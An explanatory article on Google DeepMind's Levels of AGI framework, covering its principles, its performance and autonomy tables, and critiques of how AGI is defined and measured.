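# Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: rating AI systems by performance, generality and autonomy

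## What the Levels of AGI are and why they were proposed

Levels of AGI is a framework for rating artificial intelligence (AI) systems, published in November 2023 by eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. People mostly treat AGI as a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced that threshold with a grid. Its rows rank how well systems perform compared with people, and its columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a small set of tasks, from general ones. A second table ranks systems by how much they do without a person, from a simple tool to an independent agent.

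A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems and people can take the same test. A percentile gives a score's place within a group. Someone at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 percent of the group.

The eight authors are Meredith Ringel Morris (who directs DeepMind's research on how people interact with AI), Allan Dafoe, Clement Farabet, Aleksandra Faust, Noah Fiedel, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Tris Warkentin and Shane Legg (a co-founder of DeepMind). They put the paper online on 4 November 2023, before peer review, and revised it in January 2024, adding references and small clarifications after readers' comments. In July 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it as a position paper, its category for papers that argue for a view. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) retitled it *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing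 Progress on the Path to AGI* to match. In the fifth online version, from September 2025, Level 4 is called "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso".

Three of the eight authors also worked on a sequel, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). In it, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues describe the levels as a first step and write that the field still lacks a clear framework for measuring progress.

### The dispute over whether AGI had arrived

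Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Legg coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It caught on among computer scientists who disliked where their field was going. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that they thought their colleagues were spending too much effort on machines that mastered single tasks, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and wanted a name for the original goal of a broadly capable machine.

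The vagueness of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) did little harm while no system came close to meeting any definition of it. That changed with large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write, translate, summarize and program on request. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft wrote that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, showed "sparks" of AGI. That October Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the most advanced language models were already AGI.

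*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, argued that the new models counted as AGI because of their generality. Earlier systems did the tasks that engineers had trained them for, while the new models could discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages and attempt tasks that a user had only just described. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that the models also invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong, but regarded these as the flaws of an early AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that was feeble by later standards but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer.

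The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied about a week later. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) held the same models to a stricter definition that required reliability. He concluded that they failed it because they could not dependably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis had also asked Legg on X what he thought of his Google colleagues' argument. By their account, he politely agreed that his colleagues had lowered the standard for AGI.

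The disagreement was partly about facts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig believed that the models were competent at nearly any information task that a person can pose in words and score. Marcus and Davis thought this was plainly false, and gave examples such as cross-examining a hostile witness or understanding a full-length book. The two sides also disagreed about what "AGI" means, which no experiment could have settled. Even if they had agreed on every test score, one side could still have called the models AGI because of their breadth, while the other disagreed because they were unreliable.

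A few weeks later, Morris and colleagues released their framework, citing this confusion as the reason for it. Morris (2024) guessed in *Levels of AGI*, her summary of the work, that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions. She wanted shared terms so that researchers could compare models and forecast progress, and so that policymakers could write clear criteria. Some governments' AI strategies already refer to AGI, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of it.

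People still announce AGI without defining it, as they did with the models of 2023. In September 2026, after OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Some people who make the claim do argue for it at length. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four of the university's academics did so in an invited comment for *Nature*. Her account begins with Alan Turing's test of 1950, as does that of Morris and colleagues.

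### Nine earlier definitions

The paper works through nine definitions of AGI, or of something close to it, and draws a lesson from each.

Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models already pass some versions of it. Morris and colleagues think this mainly shows how easy people are to fool, so they consider passing a poor measure of what a machine can do. But they agree with Turing that whether a machine "thinks" is a separate question from what it can do, which is much easier to measure.

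Strong AI is the philosopher John Searle's name for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really would have a mind, with understanding and other mental states. Nobody can apply this definition because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious.

Gubrud's 1997 definition compares machines with the brain. It asks for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. Morris and colleagues answer that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, succeed without learning in the way people do, so AGI need not copy the brain. (This is a little quick. The success of transformers in 2023 showed that a machine can do a great deal without brain-like learning. It could not show that a machine can do everything that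 way.)

Legg and Goertzel define AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The paper considers it a strength that this definition leaves out physical work, so an AGI needs no robot body. But the definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Anyone rating a real system has to decide both, and most of the difficulty in using the framework comes from those decisions.

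Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, defines AGI as a system that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on learning, which is a metacognitive task (a task about one's own thinking or learning).

Two definitions measure AGI by money. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition usefully ignores how a system works inside and provides a standard to measure against. But some abilities that are part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear price, and law or custom might keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, prefers the term "artificial capable intelligence" and proposes testing for it by giving a system $100,000 and seeing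 whether it can make $1 million. Morris and colleagues like that the test is a long, many-step task in the real world, but they object that it is narrower than OpenAI's definition and that profit alone is a risky goal to give a machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist".

Marcus's definition calls for flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. He attached five tests to it:

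- understand a film;
- understand a novel;
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write a 10,000-line program without bugs;
- turn a mathematical proof from ordinary language into symbols.

Morris and colleagues welcome a definition that comes with tests and covers both breadth and reliability. But they note that although failing some of the five tests shows that a system is not an AGI, passing all of them doesn't show that it is one, because it might still fail at many other tasks. One of the five, the kitchen test, also requires a robot.

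The last view is that of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Morris and colleagues agree with them that generality is essential but argue that it is not enough. If a model will attempt any programming problem but often gets the answer wrong, its breadth is not yet very useful.

The paper uses these nine assessments to derive six principles for a usable definition of AGI. The principle that most visibly affects the framework is that generality and performance need to be measured separately.

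### The two tables

The first table classifies systems by what they can do, with one column for narrow systems and one for general ones. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. The table has five levels of performance, plus a Level 0 for things that involve no AI. Levels 2 to 4 are defined by percentiles of skilled adults, meaning adults who have the skill a task needs.

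Morris and colleagues also placed several of the earlier definitions on their own scale, which shows how far apart those definitions were:

| Performance level | Compared with people | Earlier definitions of AGI that fit here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg and Goertzel; Shanahan; Suleyman |
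| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every person | |

A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table ranks systems only by ability, so it has no natural place for definitions of AGI based on consciousness or likeness to the brain.

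Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI sits three levels below OpenAI's, so a system between them would be an AGI by one definition but not the other. OpenAI's placement at Level 4 is debatable, because its charter does not say *which* humans a system must outperform, and beating the typical worker at most jobs sounds more like Level 2 or 3. Morris and colleagues themselves expect AI to start replacing labor in more and more industries at the Expert level (Level 3).

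AI abilities turned out to be jagged, strong at some tasks and weak at others, so a long time could pass between a system meeting one definition of AGI and a system meeting the next. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, points out that if AI had improved evenly, a system might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. The differences between them might then have mattered little.

Some psychologists reject the idea of a general column. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people, because cognitive abilities trade off against each other, as in young children, who learn fast but plan badly. Much of this objection does not apply to the table, which requires only that a system do many different tasks to a measurable standard, not that one underlying faculty do them all. The objection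 is stronger when a rater has to combine many uneven scores into one level.

The second table is meant to help people decide how to use a system and anticipate what might go wrong. It lists six levels of autonomy (No AI, Tool, Consultant, Collaborator, Expert and Agent), with examples of the risks at each. Morris and colleagues keep the two tables separate because a more capable system makes more autonomy possible but not necessarily desirable.

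### The model: levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues took the idea of numbered levels from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 feature controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, but only drives under set conditions, such as on a motorway or within one district. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a typical driver could. Morris and colleagues thought these levels had made it possible to discuss progress and policy on self-driving cars clearly, and they hoped to do the same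 for AGI.

The analogy is limited because the driving levels describe how a person and a machine divide a task and do not rank ability. SAE International (2021) states that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 on closed tracks for decades. A Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far more advanced technology. The manufacturer also assigns a car's level based on what it designed the system to do, not on test results, so a Level 3 car remains Level 3 even if the person behind the wheel falls asleep.

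Unlike the driving levels, the first table of the AGI framework ranks systems by how well they perform, and only measurement against people can justify a system's place in it. Morris and colleagues estimate that a Level 5 self-driving car would probably count as Level 4 or 5 in their narrow column, so the two sets of numbers don't match even for cars. The second table is more similar to the driving levels because it also describes how work is divided between the person and the machine.

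The two schemes also treat breadth differently. The engineers at SAE recognized that a system's role is separate from the conditions in which it can play that role, but they combined the two into one number for simplicity. Anyone describing a Level 4 car therefore has to add where and when it can drive. Morris and colleagues gave breadth its own column, so their first table can include a chess program that beats every human player and a chatbot that does many things passably, without ranking one above the other.

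## Deciding what counts as evidence: the six principles

A rater first has to decide which facts about a system matter. One person may cite a model's exam results as evidence of AGI, another may cite the money it earns, and a third may object that it isn't conscious. To settle disputes like this, Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the nine earlier definitions. Two of them shaped the table by requiring it to measure both generality and performance and to describe a path instead of an endpoint. The other four cover what to test and under what conditions.

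### Capabilities, not processes

The first principle is to judge a system by its results on tasks, regardless of how it achieves them. Consciousness, sentience (the ability to have feelings) and humanlike thinking don't affect its rating. Morris and colleagues want to separate what AGI requires from what is merely interesting to study. They add in a footnote that a later definition might include processes if interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, makes them measurable.

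Under this principle, a critic who argues that a language model can't be an AGI has to name a task that the model can't do. The argument that it only predicts the next word is not enough.

Four years earlier, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance on tasks is the wrong thing to measure. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes a general ability. Chollet pointed out that the same inference doesn't work for machines, because engineers can write their own knowledge of a game into a program or give it vastly more practice than any person could have. In either case, the score is weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

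Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of video-game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and plays its move. With enough stored situations it could master any video game, but it would be helpless in a situation unlike any it had stored. Chollet also gave the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

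Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. In a training phase, the system meets situations from some task, gets feedback and generates a program for handling that task. In an evaluation phase, the program faces new situations and gets a score. The score measures the skill of the program. To find the intelligence of the system that produced it, one must also take into account:

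- priors, meaning the knowledge the system had at the start;
- experience, meaning how much practice it needed;
- generalization difficulty, meaning roughly how far the new situations differ from those it practiced on.

If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they could not have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A finished chess program only applies a skill, so the intelligence behind it belongs to its engineers.

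Morris and colleagues cite this paper and accept much of it. Their general column requires the ability to learn new skills, which they call "essential to generality" because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks to any AGI benchmark. The program with the stored moves would fail on both counts. The narrow column leaves little to dispute, because Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when one only wants the system to do the task.

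For general systems, though, I would call this half an answer if the framework went no further than its text.

 

Learning is one kind of task among many in the framework, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether a system must pass metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, to earn a level. Depending on the pass mark, a system that got its skills from large amounts of training data could fail at learning and still reach Level 2. The levels also measure only final performance. If one system learns a new card game in five hands and another takes five million, they get the same level as long as both end up as good as the median skilled player.

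Burnell and colleagues make learning one of ten mental faculties, each with its own score, and want testers to keep the tasks private and give people and machines the same instructions and examples. This would expose a system that can't learn anything new, but it doesn't account for how much data went into training the system. That is reasonable for some purposes. An employer or a regulator may care only that a system can do a job, and a skill that took a lot of data to learn works as well as one that took little, until the job changes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all there is to it.

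Learning is also hard to test. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few pairs of colored grids and asks the test-taker to work out the rule that turns one into the other. He designed it so that memorized knowledge would not help. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, believes that the leading models have trained on so many similar puzzles that they need to learn less during the test. As evidence, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's private code of numbers for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation's newest test uses unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of moves a system needs with the number people need.

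The foundation found that clue by reading the model's reasoning, so a rater who refused to look at processes would have missed it. The principle is most defensible if it keeps processes out of the *definition* of AGI but lets raters use them to judge whether a score predicts performance on other tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that without knowing more about how that model works, he was less confident about what it can and can't do. Researchers can sometimes turn such a doubt into a test of capability. *PotARCin* (2026), for example, tests whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can reuse the rule on closely related ones.

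### Generality and performance

A rater needs to know both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. Morris and colleagues included this principle because all nine earlier definitions emphasized generality to some degree, but some set no standard of performance. If a developer announced AGI because its model could converse in 200 languages, a rater would ask how well it spoke each one and what else it could do.

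Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried out a more plausible claim: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based purely on task performance supported it. Definitions that place systems on a scale of capabilities, as Levels of AGI does, did not. The claim relies heavily on the word "many", whereas the DeepMind table asks for a minimum performance on *most* tasks. It also doesn't specify which adults, which tasks or what conditions. (Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so another rater might have reached different verdicts.)

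In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight meanings that researchers give "generality", including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its success on material it has never seen. They argue that researchers use the word to put off deciding what a system is for. Morris and colleagues define it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance, which is precise enough to use only once someone has drawn up the list of tasks.

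### Cognitive and metacognitive, not physical, tasks

Under the third principle, a general system must handle mental tasks, including metacognitive ones, but does not need a body. Morris and colleagues say physical skills would make a system more general, but they note that most earlier definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that robots' physical abilities seem to lag behind AI's non-physical ones.

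Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once proposed that a machine should have to enter an average American home and make coffee to count as an AGI. The framework doesn't require physical tasks like this, so a system that can't make coffee could still be an AGI. But answering confidently when it should have asked for clarification does count against a system, because knowing when to ask for help is a metacognitive task.

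The main counterargument is that thinking may depend on having a body. People learn what "heavy" and "slippery" mean by lifting and dropping things, and they may draw on that experience when they judge whether a stack of boxes will fall. A system that has only read about boxes might lack this knowledge and so fail at tasks that look purely mental. Morris and colleagues accept that this could be true, and say developers might then have to give some systems bodies to reach AGI. But that concerns how to build an AGI, and a rater only needs to recognize one. If systems without bodies do lack some kind of knowledge, tests of reasoning about everyday objects should reveal it. This seems a good reply, as long as the benchmark includes such tests.

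It does not answer people who think that physical skill matters in its own right. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call the exclusion of physical tasks "unexplained", since such tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones. They regard putting the mental above the physical as a value judgment that could influence which machines people build. The slow progress of robots is a weak reason for the exclusion, because it shows only that a physical requirement would delay AGI. Chollet has a somewhat better reason for leaving out innate bodily reflexes, which he considers too specific to matter unless one wants to build an artificial human body. But that reason does not cover cooking or nursing, which involve much more than reflexes.

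The exclusion of physical tasks is best treated as a convention. Readers of a rating have to remember it, because a system could be a Competent AGI and still be unable to do a large share of the world's paid work. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind have since narrowed the exclusion slightly by including control of a body or robot in their list of abilities, although they leave touch and smell for later.

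### Potential, not deployment

Morris and colleagues argue that a system qualifies as an AGI once it has demonstrated the required performance, even if nobody has deployed it in the world. If deployment were a condition, the rating would depend on laws, public attitudes and safety concerns as well as performance. Testing without deployment also lets researchers study dangerous abilities in a sealed environment.

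Suppose a model diagnoses patients as well as skilled doctors do in a controlled trial, but regulators forbid hospitals to use it. Under this principle, the model still counts as matching doctors, at least in diagnosis, even though it has not treated anyone.

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count it among the definitions based on economic value. The test fits the principle because it considers only what machines could do. A stricter economic view counts only the work that machines have already taken over from people.

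There is a good case for the stricter view. Whoever writes a test decides which parts of a job to include, while an employer soon discovers what the test left out and pays for the mistakes. It is also easier for a developer to train a model to do well on a known test than across a whole labor market. If no employer wants a system that supposedly matches skilled workers, the test may be flawed.

But employers consider much more than ability. They may keep workers whom a system could replace, because the law requires it or customers prefer people. They may also replace workers with a system that does the job worse but costs less. Profit is an even less direct measure of ability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognize AGI only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Competition could keep a company from reaching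 that figure, however capable its systems were.

Replacing human work is useful evidence of a system's ability but a poor definition of it. The principle allows raters to use such evidence, since Morris and colleagues say only that deployment should not be a requirement. Tests made from real work tasks offer a compromise. OpenAI has one, called GDPval, but the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. This left open whether the model met OpenAI's own economic definition of AGI.

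### Ecological validity

A test has ecological validity if it closely resembles real tasks that people value. Morris and colleagues include social and artistic value as well as economic value. They warn that the measures easiest to automate may miss the skills people want from an AGI, and they are willing to use open-ended tasks that need human judges. If a developer claims that its model is as good as a lawyer because it passed the bar exam, a rater should treat the exam as weak evidence and ask how well the model advises clients or drafts contracts.

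The previous principle concerns what a system could do, which fits awkwardly with Morris and colleagues' call for benchmarks that approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance". They want such benchmarks partly because ordinary users of the image generator DALL-E 2 often couldn't get the quality it was capable of. The two principles don't contradict each other outright, since a test can imitate real use without deployment, but someone still has to choose who operates the system during the test. An expert with specially written software will show the system's potential, while a typical user will show what most people can expect from it.

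A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to a task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same ARC test in September 2026. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. They also say that tests of mental faculties can't replace trials of the particular work a system will do. A sensible rater would publish the results from both harnesses and describe the test conditions.

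Ecological validity also conflicts with the best answer to Chollet, which is to test learning with tasks the system has never seen. The ARC games avoid language, numbers and familiar objects for this reason. People tend to have written at length about the tasks they value, so a model has probably seen many examples in training. The more a test resembles ordinary work, the harder it is to tell learning from recall. Private tests made from new cases would help, but a benchmark probably needs both unfamiliar tasks and tasks that people value.

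### Values in the choice of tasks

Choosing benchmark tasks that people value requires deciding whose values count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2024 that no definition of AGI can avoid this decision. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that, like health, it both describes and evaluates. Calling behavior intelligent partly means calling it good or desirable, so choosing tasks to measure intelligence means choosing which behavior to value. As an example, they cite Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. This implies that arithmetic and sticking to facts, which the models were bad at, are less important, but the two did not explain why.

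Morris and colleagues present Levels of AGI as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. In their 2024 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best standard for one of these purposes may not be the best for the others. The best standard for assessing risk, for instance, depends on whether one worries more about human extinction or about harms that AI is already causing. They also point out that Morris and colleagues make a value judgment when they reject purely economic definitions because people value other things too. Other researchers have made a similar criticism of the driving levels that inspired the framework, arguing that they look like neutral description but promote automation as the future of transport.

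Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) are less critical of the framework. They say it arguably reduces the problem, because a standard that lists the risks at each level also shows which values its makers put first. They still want researchers to replace AGI as the field's main goal with many specific goals.

Morris and colleagues concede part of this. They decline to propose a benchmark because the work is complex and they want "a wide range of perspectives" from different organizations and disciplines. They also want a procedure for agreeing on new tasks. If the right tasks followed from the science alone, one laboratory could have published a list. But the people they mention are mostly experts, while their critics also want the communities that AI affects to have a say.

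Even under this critique, how well a system does is still a matter of fact once people have agreed on the tasks and the scoring. But Chollet, who wants a rigorous measure, also says that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". A rating therefore holds only for a particular list of tasks, and the rater should publish the list and say who chose it. Aguilera Briones would also have the rater say who profits from the verdict and who may revise the standard. These are fair questions to ask of Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of systems that its scale rates.

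### The path, not a single endpoint

The last principle is to describe stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint, so a rater can report partial progress. Morris and colleagues hope each level will eventually have its own tests, known risks and changes in how people work with AI. They also like that a scale can include several definitions of AGI at once.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman closed by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim that people may look back on the model as a beginning, whether or not it passed any test. The framework can't settle that kind of claim, but it can replace it with one that evidence could settle, such as that Astra performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

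Progress can also be measured as a percentage. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a single endpoint, matching the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores each system against it. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. A percentage records small improvements that a coarse level would hide. But 57% doesn't show which abilities are missing, and a scale that ends at a well-educated adult can't distinguish an expert system from a superhuman one. Levels continue past that point, though they don't show how far apart the stages are. A system might take one year to get from Level 1 to Level 2 and ten more to reach Level 3.

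A scale also still implies a single direction of progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to this because they doubt that the field should have a single goal, and replacing one endpoint with a series of milestones doesn't answer their objection. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know how capable a system is, since a rater can measure a system's capability without believing that anyone should build a more capable one.

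## Measuring performance against skilled adults

Morris and colleagues define performance as how a system's results on a task compare with people's results, so a system has a separate performance level for each task. Its overall rating depends on the level it reaches on most of them. A system is at Level 1 (Emerging) on a task if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4 (Competent, Expert and Exceptional) start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Level 5 (Superhuman) requires outperforming 100% of humans, so tying with the best person in the world is not enough.

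Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which they say in a footnote describes the level better. They cite another DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for the new name. The threshold is still the top 1 percent of skilled adults. The new name does seem to fit better, since "virtuoso" suggests one of a few dozen great performers, while the top 1 percent of a profession of a million people is ten thousand people.

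### Counting only people who have the skill

Morris and colleagues give the example of writing in English. The reference group (the people with whom a rater compares the system) includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. It excludes people who speak only Mandarin, although including them would make the system look better.

Comparing a system with skilled adults rather than all adults matters more when the skill is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 adults can program, and that every one of them outscores the other 900 on a programming test. A system at the median of the programmers beats 50 programmers and all 900 non-programmers, or 95% of adults. But a system that beats 90% of adults may have beaten only the 900 who can't program. Such a system belongs at Level 1 because it is no better than the worst programmer, even though "better than 90% of people" sounds like Level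 3.

The same calculation works for other skills. If a share *s* of adults have a skill and all of them outscore the adults who don't, then a system that matches or beats a share *p* of the skilled adults matches or beats a share (1 − *s*) + *s* × *p* of all adults. The table shows the results for a common skill, a less common one and a rare one.

| Share of adults who have the skill | Competent system matches or beats | Expert system matches or beats | Exceptional system matches or beats |
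|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% of all adults | 91% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 95% of all adults | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.5% of all adults | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Comparing a system with all adults or only with skilled ones makes little difference when nearly everyone has the skill. The choice matters more for a rare skill, because even a Competent system is in the top half percent of the population, and a comparison with the general public would not separate mediocre systems from excellent ones.

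The assumption that all skilled people outscore everyone else is reasonable for programming or reading Japanese, which nobody can do without learning. It is less reasonable for things everyone does to some extent, such as comforting a friend or noticing a lie. For those tasks, it is hard to say who counts as skilled.

### Gaps in the scale

Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people, while Level 2 compares it with skilled adults. This leaves no obvious place for a system that programs better than 20% of programmers. It is much more than "somewhat better" than a person who can't write a working program, but it is well short of Level 2 (Competent). The sensible reading is that Level 1 extends up to the median of skilled adults. Level 1 would then be very wide, including both a system that barely beats a non-programmer and one that beats 49% of programmers.

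The bottom of the scale has a similar gap. Level 0 is for things that involve no AI, so an AI system that does worse than an unskilled person has no level. On a task like translating Japanese, an unskilled person produces nothing useful, so a system that also produces nothing is "equal to" that person and arguably reaches Level 1. These cases matter less because few people need to distinguish between systems that are not useful.

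A more serious problem is that "skilled" has no cut-off. The standard in the English example is low, since plenty of fluent, literate adults write nothing longer than a text message. By a similar standard, one rater might count anyone who has finished a beginner's course as a skilled programmer, while another might count only people who program for a living. Suppose that 10 of the 100 programmers in the illustration are professionals and outscore the 90 amateurs. A system that beats all the amateurs and none of the professionals is Expert if the rater counts everyone who can program, but only Emerging if the rater counts just the professionals, even though its test results are the same.

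Aguilera Briones makes the related criticism that "better than a human" can't be scored until someone specifies which human, because the median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert in the field and the whole of humanity all set different thresholds. On this criterion, Aguilera Briones gives Levels of AGI a middling mark, arguing that the link between percentiles and levels needs more specification. The highest mark goes to the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, a well-educated adult, partly because psychologists already have norms for how people score on many mental tests.

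Existing norms are an advantage, but "well-educated" needs a cut-off too. Most well-educated adults also can't program or read an X-ray, so their performance is a low standard for specialist tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standardized benchmark. Whoever builds one will have to define the skilled group for every task. A reasonable default is the people who would otherwise do the work, such as licensed doctors for diagnosis. This would also fit the principle of ecological validity, because it compares the system with the people it might assist or replace.

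#### Easy tasks and rare skills

Percentiles also give odd results on easy tasks. Suppose 60% of skilled adults get full marks on a spelling test. A system that gets full marks does at least as well as everyone, so it is rated Exceptional. A single mistake would put it behind 60% of the adults and drop it to Emerging. No system can be Superhuman on this test, because none can beat full marks. A benchmark designer could fix this by using harder tests or counting speed as well as accuracy, and would have to do so throughout the benchmark for Level 5 to be attainable.

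Very few people can do some tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Morris and colleagues compare DeepMind's AlphaFold with the world's top scientists on this task. If only twelve people can do a task, a system that beats eleven of them is Expert, because it does at least as well as 92% of them. It can be Exceptional only by tying with the best of the twelve, and it is Superhuman if it beats them all.

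When many people have a skill, a rater can test only a sample of them, which is enough to find the median but not the 99th percentile. A random sample of 100 skilled adults has about a 37% chance of containing nobody from the top 1 percent, so a system could beat everyone in the sample without being Exceptional. Level 5 is even harder to establish because the rater has to find the best people in the world. Official rankings make this feasible for chess, but no world ranking exists for summarizing reports.

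Other tasks may be impossible for any human. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. They reason that such a system outperforms all humans by definition, so Superhuman systems may also be more general than systems at lower levels. But if nobody can do a task, any success at it is Superhuman. A program that correctly interpreted one bat call in a hundred would be at Level 5 for that task, the same level as a program that interpreted all of them. For tasks like this, a rater would do better to report how often the system succeeds and leave the level blank.

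#### Whether people may use tools

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They think the answer may depend on the task, and give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing the car with someone driving without any modern safety technology would not be a very informative way to judge whether it is safe enough, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some of it.

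If people may use whatever tools are normal for the work, ratings go out of date. When, for example, most programmers start using a better coding assistant, the median programmer improves, and an unchanged system that was rated Competent last year could be rated Emerging this year. A system's rating could rise instead if people relied on AI so much that their own skills declined and the rater then tested them without it.

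Level 5 requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. No system could do this if people were allowed to use it during the comparison, because anyone could copy its answers and tie with it. A rating therefore needs to specify which tools people had and when the comparison took place.

### Nobody is skilled at most tasks

A system is compared with programmers on a programming task, lawyers on a contract and translators on a translation. A general system is Competent only if it matches the median of the relevant group on most tasks. Although "Competent" describes modest performance on a single task, a Competent general system would have a broader range of skills than any person, because nobody has learned most of them.

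Even people who had learned all the skills would rarely do well at every one. Suppose everyone in a group has the same ten skills, and being good at one doesn't make a person more or less likely to be good at another. Each person then has a 1 in 2 chance of being at or above the median in any given skill, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being at or above it in all ten.

People who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, which raises the share who are above the median in all ten. If every pair of skills had a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and the scores followed a bell curve, the share would be 1 in 11. If the correlation were perfect, the share would be one half, because the same people would be above the median in every skill.

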